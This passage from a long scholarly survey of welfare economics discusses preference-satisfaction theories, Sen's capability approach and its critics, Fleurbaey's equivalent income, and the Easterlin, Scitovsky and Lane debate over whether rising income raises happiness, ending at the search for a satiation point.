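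The natural fix is to count only desires about one's own life, which Parfit called the *Success Theory*. This also excludes many of the commitments Sen had described, such as the wish for torture to end. But it is hard to say where a person's own life stops. A woman whose brother recovers without her knowledge is in almost the same position as the traveller, yet some people will feel that the recovery is good for her because her brother is part of her life. Parfit thought a parent's life could go worse if his children's lives went badly because of how he had brought them up, even if he never found out. The parent's wish to be a good parent is about his own life, but whether it is fulfilled depends on events far away.

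Parfit also showed that it matters how we count desires. He imagined offering to make someone addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure. Each morning she will have a very strong desire for an injection, and the desire will become painful if she has to wait more than an hour, but she will always have a free supply. If her welfare is the total of her satisfied desires, the offer is a good one, because it adds a strong desire and satisfies it every day. Almost everyone would refuse it. Parfit suggested counting only *global* preferences, which are about whole lives or large parts of them, and most people would prefer a life without the drug.

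This also helps with deprivation. The woman who wants only two meals a day and her son's survival has a larger share of her desires satisfied than the one who wants a promotion and a larger kitchen. But if we ask the first woman which whole life she would rather have, she will very likely choose the second woman's, since people can still prefer a life with things they have stopped hoping for.

### How far Sen was from Mill

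Sen usually contrasted capability with the utility of the classical utilitarians, who included John Stuart Mill. In 2006 the philosopher L. W. Sumner argued that the two views are much closer than they appear, since we can read either one subjectively or objectively. Mill may have thought that poetry is part of a happy life because people who know both poetry and the game of pushpin prefer poetry, which is the subjective reading, or because poetry exercises higher faculties that are good for us anyway, which is the objective one. Similarly, Sen may have thought that a capability matters because people value it, or that they value it because it matters. Sumner held that the two views differ little when we read both the same way, and that they had different purposes in any case.

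Mill even had an answer to adaptation. *Capability, Happiness and Adaptation in Sen and J. S. Mill* (2006) points out that he distinguished happiness from contentment. A creature with few needs is easily contented, but Mill denied that this makes it happier than one with greater powers and more frustrations. Mill could therefore describe Sen's poor, overworked man as content but not happy.

In his Cambridge lectures, Sen had already refused to stretch the word "happy" in a similar way. He also had reason to resist the full convergence, because capability includes lives that a person could lead but does not, while Mill's happiness covers only the life she leads. Mill did think, however, that choosing for oneself is part of a happy life.

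Sumner's argument is persuasive about Mill but of limited help to the economists whom Sen was mainly criticising. If utility means a life rich in the exercise of our higher faculties, economists cannot infer it from a shopper's purchases or from her answer when asked how satisfied she is. They can defend utility against Sen's examples by adopting Mill's meaning, but they then have to find a new way to measure it.

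### Freedom, or what goods do for people

The philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked the idea of capability from another direction. In *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities*, he agreed with Sen that something important lies between a person's goods and her mental reactions to them. He called it *midfare*, and complained that Sen's 1979 lecture had used "capability" to mean both midfare and freedom. For example, when a mother feeds her baby, the food does the baby good before the baby feels anything about it, but the baby is not free to nourish itself and exercises no ability in being fed.

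Sen's later terms answer part of the complaint. In his 1985 model, the baby's nourishment is a functioning, *b*<sub>i</sub>, and what a person is free to achieve is the set *Q*<sub>i</sub>. But he still treated freedom as the main thing to look at. Olsaretti (2005) describes the dilemma Cohen saw here. Either "freedom" covers too much, or Sen has an "athletic" view of well-being, in which nothing does us good unless we actively bring it about. Yet villagers who no longer catch malaria because a government drained a swamp are better off, even though they did nothing to achieve it.

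Sen answered that the villagers are freer in a real sense, because they now have a life they would choose if the choice were theirs. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, also defended him against the charge of athleticism, arguing that freedom depends on whether people's preferences prevail, whoever drains the swamp. This is a good reply for adults, but it does not cover the baby. It also brings preference back into the theory. Draining the swamp adds to the villagers' freedom, not just their health, because they would prefer to be without malaria. If someone had grown so used to the fever that she no longer minded it, the reply would need to appeal to what she has reason to prefer.

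### Who decides what people have reason to value

Sen often wrote that capability is the freedom to achieve what a person has "reason to value", and the economist Robert Sugden asked who judges those reasons. Sugden's *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire, Whatever We Might Desire* (2006) traced the difficulty to two ideas that both Mill and Sen accepted: that freedom is an important part of well-being, and that people's actual desires may be a poor guide to their well-being because those desires have adapted to their circumstances. Sen therefore tied well-being to what people have reason to desire, and looked to democratic politics to help settle what that is. Sugden preferred an approach closer to Mill's, which values the opportunity to get whatever one might turn out to desire.

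Suppose a town concludes after debate that nobody has reason to value gambling, and closes its betting shops. A woman who enjoyed an occasional bet has lost an option, but if her capability includes only what people have reason to value, the town will record no loss to her. Officials need not say that they are restricting her freedom for her own good, because by their measure they have not restricted it.

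Sen could reply that the reflection he asked for begins with the person herself, who may ask what she values without putting the answer to a vote. He could also reply that he never meant capability to cover all of freedom, so people can still object to how the town treated the woman. *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* similarly concludes that the criticism succeeds against a narrow reading of Sen's approach, which Sen himself would say leaves too little room for liberty. The criticism has less force against a broad reading, and Nussbaum follows Mill in leaving people free to act on whatever desires they have if they do not harm others.

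These replies are stronger as arguments against coercing the woman than as arguments against judging what is good for people when spending public money. A town that can afford either a library or a racecourse has to decide which would add more to people's lives, and it cannot leave that to each citizen's private reflection. Sugden's alternative gives the town little guidance. If we value opportunities without judging their worth, we can say that a town with both buildings offers more than a town with one, but we can compare the library with the racecourse only by counting opportunities or asking what people will pay. Vasanti's neighbours might also have counted her husband's freedom to beat her as an opportunity, unless they had already decided, as Mill did, that preventing harm comes first.

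### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson defended the use of preferences without defending the theory that welfare consists in satisfying them. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, thought it obvious that the theory is false. People sometimes prefer things for reasons other than their own interest, and even when they are self-interested, false beliefs can make them prefer what is worse for them. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, rejected the refined theories too, on which the preferences are informed, rational and "generally spruced up". But a thing can be good evidence of welfare without being welfare, and Hausman and McPherson held that preferences are good evidence under two conditions:

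1. The person is trying to benefit herself.
2. She is a good judge of what will benefit her, which requires that she knows the relevant facts.

This means economists have to check in each case what the second line of their old argument assumed, that people prefer what they correctly judge to be best for themselves. A commuter choosing between two trains probably meets both conditions, since she has taken both trains many times and has no principles at stake. A villager who offers £20 for a footbridge he will never cross fails the first condition, and Lonnie fails the second. A man choosing a pension at twenty-five probably fails the second too, because he does not know how the funds will do or what he will need at seventy.

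Sen's examples are much less damaging to the view that preferences are only evidence of welfare. A theory that equates welfare with satisfied preference falsely implies that a woman who no longer wants what she cannot have is not badly off for lacking it. On the evidence view, her case shows only that preferences are sometimes bad evidence. An official can then weigh a blood test or a death rate against what she says she wants, much as a doctor can order an X-ray for a patient who says that his leg feels fine.

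But this defence works only if preferences are good evidence in most of the cases where economists use them. Sarch (2015) argues that nobody has yet shown that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence we have. To test their reliability, we need another way of telling how well people's lives are going, and if we had one, we might use it instead. That problem is limited, because we know without any theory that chronic pain, hunger and the loss of a friend are usually bad for people. We can check preferences against these plain cases, then rely on them for the many small choices that nobody else could judge. How far to trust preferences about pensions, surgery or marriage is a separate question for each.

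Preferences are also better evidence for some comparisons than for others. A person's preferences may be an excellent guide to which of two jobs would be better for her, but no guide to whether she is better off than her neighbour. Sen's complaint about distortion concerned comparisons between people, as did the old objection to willingness to pay, which still applies when everyone is informed and self-interested.

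In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), Hausman argued against several prominent economists' proposals to measure happiness directly, which might seem better than relying on preferences if preferences are only evidence of welfare. He thought that "happiness" was too ambiguous for the purpose, and that the objections to identifying welfare with happiness were serious enough for economists to do better with preferences. He criticized, among others, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had defined *objective happiness* as the sum of a person's momentary pleasures. If *u*(*t*) is how good she feels at time *t*, her objective happiness over a period is the integral of *u*(*t*) over that period, so an hour at 6 counts the same as two hours at 3.

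A woman might spend an hour every evening practising the violin, with her happiness at 3 out of 10, when watching television would have put it at 6. If her well-being is the sum of her moments, she loses 3 points a day by practising. Yet she may prefer, for her own sake and not out of duty, to be someone who plays the violin. That preference reflects how her evenings fit together in a life, which a sum that counts each evening separately leaves out. A hedonist will answer that she is making a mistake, or that the pleasure of playing well will make up for the loss later. He may be right in a particular case, but if it never does and she still would not switch to television, only her preference shows what the practice is worth to her. Hausman did not dismiss happiness data, which may reveal where people misjudge what an option will be like and so improve the evidence that preferences give.

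### Equivalent income

The economist Marc Fleurbaey and others developed a measure that relies on preferences and still allows comparisons between people. It is based on willingness to pay. Suppose that Carla has asthma and an income of 30,000 a year, and would give up at most 6,000 of it to be free of the disease. For her, 30,000 with asthma is as good as 24,000 in good health, so her *equivalent income* is 24,000.

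Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, gives the general form. Let *m*<sub>i</sub> be a person's income and *z*<sub>i</sub> everything else that matters to her, such as health, working hours, safety and prices. We choose a reference level *z*<sub>0</sub>, the same for everyone. Her equivalent income *M*<sub>i</sub> is the amount that satisfies

*u*<sub>i</sub>(*M*<sub>i</sub>, *z*<sub>0</sub>) = *u*<sub>i</sub>(*m*<sub>i</sub>, *z*<sub>i</sub>),

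which is her income minus what she would pay to move from *z*<sub>i</sub> to *z*<sub>0</sub>. The function *u*<sub>i</sub> need only be ordinal, so the measure meets Robbins's objection to comparing what goes on in different people's minds. Whenever a person prefers one situation to another, it also gives her a higher equivalent income in the one she prefers.

Adding up willingness to pay favours the rich, but equivalent income, which subtracts a person's willingness to pay for a cure from their income, does not have this effect. If a man with 100,000 would pay 40,000 to be cured and a man with 10,000 would pay 1,000, an unweighted cost–benefit total counts the rich man's cure as worth forty times as much. Their equivalent incomes are 60,000 and 9,000, so an official who gives priority to the worse-off will help the poor man first. *Equivalent income and fair evaluation of health care* uses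 the measure in this way to set weights for cost–benefit analysis, and includes a pilot survey to show that it can be done.

The calculation of equivalent income leaves out felt satisfaction. Fleurbaey considers two people with the same preferences who agree about which of them has the better life. Suppose, for example, that both have asthma. One earns 30,000 but used to earn 60,000, is disappointed, and rates his life at 5 out of 10. The other earns 20,000, up from 10,000, and rates his at 7. A government that compared ratings would call the second man better off, although both men think the first is. If the first would give up 6,000 to be healthy and the second 3,000, their equivalent incomes are 24,000 and 17,000, so the first man ranks higher, as both believe he should.

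Sen had objected in 1979 that measures of this kind ignore how intensely people feel. Two people with the same preferences and circumstances get the same equivalent income even if one is ecstatic and the other miserable. Fleurbaey replies that moods can be one of the components of *z*. People care about how they feel as well as their health and work, and they can say how much income they would give up to feel better. But he refuses to let moods alone determine the comparison.

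### The choice of a reference point

Equivalent income depends on *z*<sub>0</sub>, and critics have called the choice of *z*<sub>0</sub> arbitrary. Suppose Dev, whose income is 26,000, also has asthma, but it bothers him so little that he would pay only 1,000 to be rid of it.

| | Income | Would pay for good health | Equivalent income if the reference is good health | Equivalent income if the reference is asthma |
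|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 30,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| Dev | 26,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 26,000 |

Dev is better off by the first standard and Carla by the second, though nothing about either has changed. The first result is also odd because Carla has the same illness as Dev and more money.

Fleurbaey answers that we can have moral reasons for choosing a reference. A good one describes circumstances in which it seems fair to compare people by income alone, whatever their tastes. Good health meets this test. Hardly anyone thinks one healthy person should pay higher taxes than another because she relishes her health more, but many of us think it matters when one ill person minds her illness much more than another does. With good health as the reference, Carla's greater aversion to asthma counts in her favour when a government decides whom to help.

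For other parts of life, the test gives a less definite answer. Fleurbaey suggests "some middle level" for social connections, and admits that a normal supply of public goods is hard to define. For work, a high reference wage tends to make people who don't mind working look badly off, so he leans towards a low one, which gives the benefit of the doubt to people who find work hard to bear. He would also consider adjusting prices, so that if meat is the cheaper source of protein, the reference prices make a vegetarian diet cost the same. These proposals are sensible, but each is a judgement about fairness, and officials who make different judgements will rank the same people differently.

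The oddity about Carla and Dev is harder to avoid than it seems. Fleurbaey shows that even a weaker version of Sen's dominance rule, which applies only when one life has more of everything, conflicts with respecting people's own preferences. We can again score lives for health and schooling. Iris cares three times as much about health as about schooling, and Jo the reverse.

| | Actual life (health, schooling) | A life she considers exactly as good |
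|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3, 9 | 5, 3 |
| Jo | 2, 8 | 8, 6 |

In their actual lives, Iris has more of both things than Jo, so by the rule she is better off. If each woman instead has the other life in her row, which she considers just as good, Jo has more of both and is better off by the same rule. These conclusions cannot both be true if the change leaves neither woman better or worse off. Sen was willing to leave some pairs of lives unranked, but that does not solve the problem, because the argument uses only pairs that the two principles rank. Fleurbaey gives up part of the rule and keeps people's preferences about their own lives. Sen's method of intersection keeps the rule and gives up those preferences, since it ranks lives by every acceptable set of weights and not by the weights of the person living them.

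Adding up equivalent incomes can also favour inequality. In Fleurbaey's example, two people in fair health have incomes of 100 and 200 and equivalent incomes of 80 and 150. If 10 units pass from the poorer to the richer, their equivalent incomes become 75 and 190, and the total rises from 230 to 265. To rule out every such case, we have to give absolute priority to the worst-off, as leximin does. Fleurbaey notes that many theorists of fair division welcome this result. He suggests that anyone who finds leximin too extreme could adopt a strong but limited aversion to inequality, which would keep such cases mild in practice.

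Equivalent income therefore avoids the problem with satisfaction scores, but only part of the problem with adapted desires. A woman with Carla's income and asthma who has wheezed since childhood, and has never expected anything else, might give up only 500 to be cured. Her equivalent income would then be 29,500, and a government that used this measure would give her much lower priority for treatment than Carla. Fleurbaey distinguishes the preferences people express in questionnaires or reveal in their choices from the deeper ones they would have with enough information and time to think, and he presumes that we want the deeper ones. Careful interviewers could tell the woman what breathing easily is like before asking how much she would give up for it. But if she has resigned herself to asthma, and is not merely ignorant of the alternative, she may still answer 500.

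## Lane on income, companionship and happiness, 1991 to 2002

Equivalent income turns everything that matters to a person into a sum of money. Robert Lane thought money was a poor unit for people who already have enough to live on. In books and articles from 1991 to 2002, he tried to explain why growing richer had not made them happier. He built on 1970s work by two economists, Richard Easterlin, who had compared people's incomes with how happy they said they were, and Tibor Scitovsky, who had tried to explain why a comfortable life can give so little pleasure.

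### Thirty surveys of happiness

In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?*, Easterlin (1974) collected thirty surveys from nineteen countries, dating from 1946 to 1970. Some asked people whether they were very happy, fairly happy or not very happy. Others used Hadley Cantril's ladder, on which a person describes the best and worst lives she can imagine for herself and rates where she stands between them, from 0 to 10.

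Within each country, richer people were happier. In the United States in December 1970, 29 per cent of people with incomes under $3,000 called themselves very happy. The share rose with each step in income, to 56 per cent among people with $15,000 or more. In all thirty surveys the group with the highest status was happier on average than the group with the lowest.

Differences between countries were much less regular. These are some of Cantril's results from around 1960:

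| Country | Product per head, 1961 (US dollars) | Average rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,790 | 6.6 |
| West Germany | 1,860 | 5.3 |
| Poland | 702 | 4.4 |
| Philippines | 282 | 4.9 |
| India | 140 | 3.7 |
| Nigeria | 134 | 4.8 |

Ten of Cantril's fourteen countries had average happiness ratings between 4.4 and 5.5, although the richest of the ten had more than ten times the income of the poorest. Within a single country, the ratings of the top and bottom groups differed by 1.8 points on average, even though the income gap between those groups was almost certainly smaller than the gap between the richest and poorest of the ten countries.

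Easterlin could follow only the United States over time. The share of very happy Americans rose from 39 per cent in 1946 to 53 per cent in 1957, then fell to 43 per cent in 1970, about where it had been in the late 1940s.

To explain why income seemed to matter within countries but not between them or over time, Easterlin turned to the economist James Duesenberry. On Duesenberry's model, a person's utility depends on how her spending compares with other people's:

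*U*<sub>i</sub> = *f*( *C*<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub>*C*<sub>j</sub> )

Here *C*<sub>i</sub> is what person *i* spends, and *a*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight she gives to person *j*'s spending. Suppose three people spend 20, 40 and 60, and each compares herself with the average, which is 40. Their ratios of spending to the average are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If only the first person's spending doubles, the average rises to about 47 and her ratio to 0.86, so she is happier. If everyone's spending doubles, the ratios stay the same, so nobody is happier.

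Easterlin thought people's standards rise with the incomes around them. In Cantril's interviews, an Indian labourer on about $10 a month wanted a son, some land and a cow, while an American lawyer wanted music lessons for his children and to belong to a country club. In Taiwan, income per head grew by about 40 per cent in five years, but only 20 per cent of people said their finances had improved.

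Easterlin compared happiness with height. Americans are taller than Indians, but people in both countries would probably give similar answers if asked whether they were very tall, fairly tall or not very tall, because people judge their height by those around them. The comparison also suggests a doubt about his result. The Americans really are taller, and people may likewise have become happier while also becoming stricter about what they call "very happy". His answer was that happiness, unlike height, has no scale apart from how people feel. This is true, but the surveys record only the word people pick to describe a feeling, which is not the same as the feeling.

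Easterlin warned against drawing strong conclusions from one country's history, and economists have argued ever since about whether better data support his result. Still, the finding challenged the assumption that economic growth makes people happier.

### Comfort and pleasure

Scitovsky, a Hungarian-born economist at Stanford, had contributed to the new welfare economics of the 1940s before he turned to psychology in *The Joyless Economy* (1976). Psychologists had once assumed that an animal acts only to remove a disturbance, such as hunger, and then stays inert until the next one. Reason's 1977 review of the book, *The Joyless Economy*, describes the theory that replaced this, in which animals and people also get bored and look for stimulation. They do best at some level of arousal above zero. *Comfort* means being at that level, while *pleasure* comes from changes in arousal.

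A man who comes in from the snow enjoys the fire, but someone who has spent all day in a heated house is merely comfortable. Money is very useful for buying comfort, and people who are always comfortable have fewer changes to enjoy. Scitovsky thought we give up stimulation for comfort too easily, although stimulation satisfies us more.

He also thought that much of what satisfies people has little to do with the economy. Scitovsky, in *Comfort Versus Pleasure*, discussed the stimulation people get from one another and from their own work, some of which never passes through a market. Michael Benedikt, a professor of architecture cited in Wilson Quarterly's *What Do Consumers Really Want?*, objected that comfort and stimulation are too few categories for judging what different things are worth, and proposed six, from survival to freedom. Lane credited Scitovsky with being the one economist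 to notice that people in rich societies want things they cannot buy, by which Lane meant friendship and a happy family.

### Lane's argument

We can reconstruct the argument from Lane's writings as follows:

1. Economists define welfare as utility and in practice measure it in money.
2. Above a modest income, more money adds little to a person's happiness.
3. Companionship and interesting work add more.
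4. Markets do not price these things properly, and can damage them.
5. People do not correct for this in their own choices, because they are often wrong about what will make them happy.
6. So people can satisfy more and more of their demands as consumers while becoming less happy.

Lane (1991), in *The Market Experience*, proposed judging markets by whether they make people happy and help them develop. By development he meant thinking in more complex ways, feeling in control of one's life, and having self-esteem. He argued that work is one of the two major sources of satisfaction over a lifetime, and that income contributes very little. Economists, by contrast, usually treat work as a burden for which wages compensate the worker.

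An economist can accept that people enjoy their work without giving up the theory, which requires only that the last hour of work be a burden. A nurse may love her job and still want to be paid for the tenth hour of a shift. But a government that looks only at wages and output will miss much of what she gets from the first nine hours, or what she loses if her employer makes them duller.

Lane's essay *The joyless market economy* (1998) describes the main sources of happiness and unhappiness as "market externalities". Markets may improve them, damage them or leave them unchanged, and nothing within the market corrects the result. Lane thought this was clearest in the labour market.

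Economists use "externality" more narrowly, for an effect on other people that a price does not reflect. Suppose a firm offers an engineer £5,000 more to move to another city. Her old neighbours will lose a friend, and neither she nor the firm has to pay them for it, so their loss is an externality in the economists' sense. The engineer will lose her friends too, but she can weigh that loss against the £5,000 before she accepts, so it is not an externality. If she moves and is less happy, either she cared about something besides her happiness or she misjudged what the move would be like. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth step, that people make such mistakes regularly.

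### Why more money may stop helping

Lane's simplest explanation is declining marginal utility, which economists already accepted. In *The Economist's Long Farewell* (Lane 2002), an economist called Adam argues over lunch with Dessie, a social scientist who speaks for Lane. Dessie says that if you are hungry, dinner comes first, but after dinner, if you are lonely, you will want friends more. He recommends giving up some income for companionship only once another friend would add more to happiness than another dollar, and he thinks Americans have passed that point.

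On this view, companionship is valuable because it is scarce. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in income and a 1 per cent rise in time with friends add equally to anyone's happiness. A lawyer who works 50 hours a week and sees friends for 5 would be happier if she moved one hour from work to friends, because she would lose 2 per cent of her income and gain 20 per cent more time with them. A man who works 20 hours and sees friends for 35 would be less happy after the same change, because he would lose 5 per cent of his income and gain only about 3 per cent more time. For much the same reason, Lane held that people in poor countries, where income is scarcer, still needed economic growth.

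Lane also relied on *hedonic adaptation*, the return of feelings towards their earlier level after circumstances change. A new car, for example, is exciting for a few weeks and then feels ordinary. The marketing researchers Marsha Richins and Scott Dawson, whom Lane quotes, wrote that people soon forget the pleasure of a purchase and want something else. Wanting something else is a different process, rising wants, since someone can get used to her car without starting to want a better one.

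These explanations lead to different predictions. If marginal utility declines but never reaches zero, a general rise in incomes will make people slightly happier. If people adapt fully, a rise in income will make no lasting difference to happiness, even for someone whose neighbours get no richer. If people compare themselves with others, as in Duesenberry's model, that person will stay happier as long as she stays richer than her neighbours.

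Easterlin's data count against full adaptation. Some of his surveys grouped people by social class, which in some countries was largely hereditary. People at the top there had had a lifetime to get used to their money, yet they were still happier than people at the bottom. His figures for 1970 fit declining marginal utility better. The share of very happy Americans was 18 percentage points higher among people on $7,000 to $10,000 than among those under $3,000, and another 9 points higher among people on $15,000 or more. These figures do not support Lane's stronger claim, made in a 2000 interview that Blokland reprints in *Loneliness, unhappiness, consumerism and its political consequences*, that income and well-being were no longer related in developed countries.

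None of this easily explains why happiness would *fall* as incomes rise. People who adapt completely to a higher income end up as happy as they were before, and people whose incomes all grow at the same rate keep the same rank. Unless their wants grow faster than their incomes, something else in their lives must have got worse. Lane thought their relationships had, and wrote in *The Loss of Happiness in Market Democracies* (2000) of "a kind of famine of warm interpersonal relations".

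### Mistaken beliefs and materialist values

It is puzzling that the lawyer keeps working if time with friends would make her happier than her last few hours at work. Lane told Miller in *Can't Buy Me Contentment*, a June 2000 interview, that we are not very good judges of what makes us happy and take our cues from our culture. A religious culture teaches people to pursue piety, a warrior culture honour, and ours money. This lesson served people well when they were poor, but they went on believing it after they became rich. The market now pays them in "the wrong currency", a phrase from the 1998 essay that Pollock quotes in *The Joyless Market Economy*.

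This is an objection even to treating preferences as evidence of welfare, which Hausman and McPherson accepted only if people are good judges of what will benefit them. Waligorski (2002), reviewing the book for political scientists, noted that the objection also undermines a premise of democracy. Lane complained that democracies, like markets, trust people to know what is good for them. He wanted to help people give up a misplaced dream without coercion, and admitted that changing a culture is very hard.

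Much of Lane's evidence about values comes from studies of materialism. Richins and Dawson (1992) asked people eighteen questions about how central possessions were to their lives, whether they expected possessions to make them happy, and whether they judged success by possessions. They also asked how people would spend an imaginary windfall of $20,000. Materialists would spend three times as much on themselves as other people would, and give less than half as much to friends and family. Materialists were also less satisfied with every part of life the researchers asked about, including their friends, incomes and how much fun they had.

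The questions themselves may have produced part of this result. One was whether it bothered people that they could not afford everything they would like. Someone who says yes is already reporting dissatisfaction, perhaps because she is short of money. The causes could also run the other way, if lonely or anxious people shop to cheer themselves up. In two studies by the psychologists Tim Kasser and Richard Ryan, people who ranked money high among their goals had less vitality and more depression and anxiety, but these findings are also correlations.

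A study of 260 business students, which Lane also cites, suggests that people's reasons for wanting money affect their happiness more than the money itself does. Students who wanted money for its own sake or out of pride were unhappier than the rest. Those who wanted it to support a family or give to charity were as happy as anybody else. If this is right, many people could earn money for their children without being unhappy, and the problem Lane describes applies only to some motives for pursuing income.

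Lane had better evidence that payment can change people's motives. Researchers in Switzerland asked people whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their own commune. A majority said they would, as a civic duty, when offered nothing, but far fewer did when offered payment. The payment had not changed how dangerous they thought the site was. In American experiments, people were also more willing to give blood when nobody offered to pay them. Lane inferred that material motives can crowd out moral ones. The studies support this, but they measured willingness, not happiness, so they do not show whether the Swiss villagers would have been happier with the waste site and their sense of duty or without either.

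### Happiness, depression and friends in the United States

Lane's 1998 essay reports that Americans had become less happy, and less satisfied with their marriages, jobs, finances and homes, over a quarter or half a century. The fall in general happiness is small. According to NBER's *Changing Patterns of Income and Happiness*, the share of Americans who called themselves very happy fell from 34 per cent in the early 1970s to 30 per cent in the late 1990s. Myers, in *The Third Culture*, says it fell from 35 to 32 per cent since 1957.

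In a survey of 1,500 people, a share of about a third has a margin of error of more than two percentage points either way, so a three-point change between two such surveys could easily be chance. The starting date matters too, since 1957 was a high point. Measured from 1946, happiness had risen by 1970. The share who are very happy can also fall while average happiness stays the same. If 34 per cent of people are very happy, 50 per cent pretty happy and 16 per cent not too happy, and we score these answers 3, 2 and 1, the average is 2.18. If the shares change to 30, 58 and 12, the average is still 2.18, because the very happy and not too happy shares have both fallen by four points.

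Ott (2001), in *Did the Market Depress Happiness in the US?*, concluded that American happiness was quite stable from 1972 to 1994. He also doubted that companionship had declined as much as Lane thought, and pointed out that making money and having friends need not conflict. But he allowed that markets may still have made people less happy, as Lane claimed, while more freedom or better health care made up for it. In that case, Americans could have been happier than they were. Lane's claim about markets is then compatible with a stable average, but the stable average is no evidence for it, so Lane has to show the harm in some other way.

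Lane said in the interview with Blokland that in some countries, people born after 1955 were three times as likely as their grandparents to become depressed at some point in their lives. In *Friendship or Commodities?*, Lane (1994) wrote that depression had been rising since the mid-1960s, named lack of companionship as one of its main causes, and asked whether a "rage to consume" was weakening social ties. He reasoned that people without close friends or family cope less well with unemployment, illness and other setbacks.

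Some of the increase probably comes from how depression is diagnosed and remembered. Doctors look harder for an illness once they can treat it, and a woman of eighty may have forgotten a depression she had at thirty, or never recognized it as one. Even if the whole increase is real, it shows only that depression rose in the same decades as incomes. To link the two, Lane points out that families visited each other much less than they had 25 years earlier, and that divorce becomes more common as people get richer. These changes could help explain a rise in depression, but they may have causes other than the market. For example, women who can earn a living find it easier to leave bad marriages, and may be happier as a result.

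Lane's most direct comparison of money and friends comes from *The Quality of American Life* (1976), a survey by Angus Campbell, Philip Converse and Willard Rodgers. He cites it for the finding that the number of friends a person has predicts her happiness better than the number of dollars she has. Lane himself reported that happy people make friends more easily, so some of this correlation must come from happiness leading to friendships. The correlation also does not show that another friend would do more for someone than another $5,000, because how well something predicts happiness depends on how much it varies among the people surveyed as well as on how much it matters to them. If everyone had nearly the same income, income would predict almost nothing, however important it was.

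Lane's evidence fits well with the claim that friendship and family life matter a great deal to happiness, though that claim needs little survey support. His evidence that the market caused either to decline is much weaker.

### Happiness as one good among several

Lane criticised the economy for failing to make people happy, but he thought other things mattered too. In *Diminishing Returns to Income, Companionship*, Lane (2000) named three ultimate goods: subjective well-being, human development and justice. The value of each depends on how scarce it is relative to the other two, so happiness has diminishing returns, just as income does. In a cheerful but very unjust society, a little more justice would be worth more than a little more cheerfulness.

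This lets Lane answer some of Sen's examples. He could say that the contented slave, however happy, lacks justice and has had little chance to develop. But it is hard to know when justice is scarcer than happiness, since they have no common unit. We can't say which a society is short of until we decide how much of each it ought to have, and we can't base that decision on scarcity. Trying a range of weights, as Sen did, would at least show where the answer depends on this judgement.

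### Lane and Sen

Edwards and Pellé (2011), in *Capabilities for the Miserable; Happiness for the Satisfied*, contrast Sen with Scitovsky. Both began in welfare economics and rejected its idea of well-being, but Scitovsky turned to the joy of affluent consumers and Sen to the capabilities of deprived people. Lane belongs with Scitovsky. He used reports of dissatisfaction as evidence against affluence, whereas Sen distrusted deprived people's reports of satisfaction.

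Lane and Sen would interpret Easterlin's results differently. In Cantril's surveys, Nigerians rated their lives only half a point lower than West Germans, who were about fourteen times as rich. If we trust the ratings, as Lane generally did, the extra income had added very little to the Germans' well-being. If we follow Sen, the Nigerians may have been rating their lives by what they could expect, and people in the two countries lived very differently well despite their similar scores. Easterlin, who called his results "a testimony to the adaptability of mankind", argued that our standards rise and fall with the incomes around us, which fits Sen's reading at least as well as Lane's.

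If we discount the cheerfulness of the poor, we cannot consistently take every complaint of the rich at face value, because the rich may want so much that their answers make their lives look worse than they are. A man who is miserable about his small kitchen is not badly off in the way that a hungry man is.

If we used Sen's measure for the poor and Lane's for the rich, we could not compare the two groups, and many people belong to both. For example, a widow on a small pension in a rich country may be short of both heating and company, and may have stopped complaining about either.

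Lane's case is stronger when it rests on depression and loneliness than on the share of people who are very happy. Even Sen trusted people's reports of pain, and severe depression is similar because it is bad for a person whatever standard she uses to judge her life. Companionship is both a source of happiness and a functioning in Sen's sense. Nussbaum included affiliation in her list of central capabilities, and a person without friends lacks it even if she has got used to being alone.

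Sen and Lane also agreed that people can get what they prefer without living well, because circumstances shape their preferences. Sen thought that deprived people learn to want less than would be good for them, while Lane thought that people in a market culture learn to want more of things that do them little good. Both denied that people's income, or their ability to satisfy their wants by spending it, measures how well they live, and both counted happiness as one good among several.

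Sen and Lane differ more over choice. Suppose the lawyer has thought about it and still prefers working fifty hours a week to spending more evenings with friends. Lane would suspect that her culture has misled her, and would count her loneliness as a loss. Sen would first ask what else she could have done. If she could have worked less and seen more of her friends, her capability includes that life even though she did not choose it. But that life also depends on her friends having time for her. If they all work until nine, she cannot choose it.

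## Does more income raise life satisfaction? The evidence from 2003 to 2026

Lane's argument depends on the premise that, above a modest income, more money adds little to happiness. Researchers have tested this premise mostly with *life satisfaction*, a person's own rating of her life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Some compare richer and poorer people in the same country, others compare richer and poorer countries, and others follow a country as it grows. These comparisons can produce different results, as they did in Easterlin's surveys.

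### Why "no limit" and "little gain" can both be true

In comparisons between people and between countries, satisfaction tends to rise with the logarithm of income, so equal *percentage* increases in income go with equal gains in satisfaction. Suppose that

satisfaction = *a* + 0.3 ln(income),

where *a* is a constant and 0.3 is a slope chosen for illustration. Doubling any income then adds 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21 points. An extra 10,000 adds less and less:

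| Starting income | Gain from an extra 10,000 | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 250,000 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

This curve has no *satiation point*, an income beyond which more money adds nothing. It is a straight line when income is plotted on a logarithmic scale. But someone on 100,000 who gets another 10,000 gains only 0.03 points of life satisfaction. She would probably never notice a gain that small, even if she had to accept a longer commute to get the raise.

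The curve also gives new support to Pigou's argument for helping the poor. If we take 10,000 from someone on 110,000 and give it to someone on 20,000, the first loses 0.03 points and the second gains 0.12. Robbins would ask how we know that a point means the same to both of them.

### The search for a satiation point

Many writers have claimed that such a point exists. The economist Richard Layard put it at a national income of $15,000 per head, and others have put it between $8,000 and $25,000. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, found no sign of such a point when they compared countries. They tested the idea more directly in a later paper.

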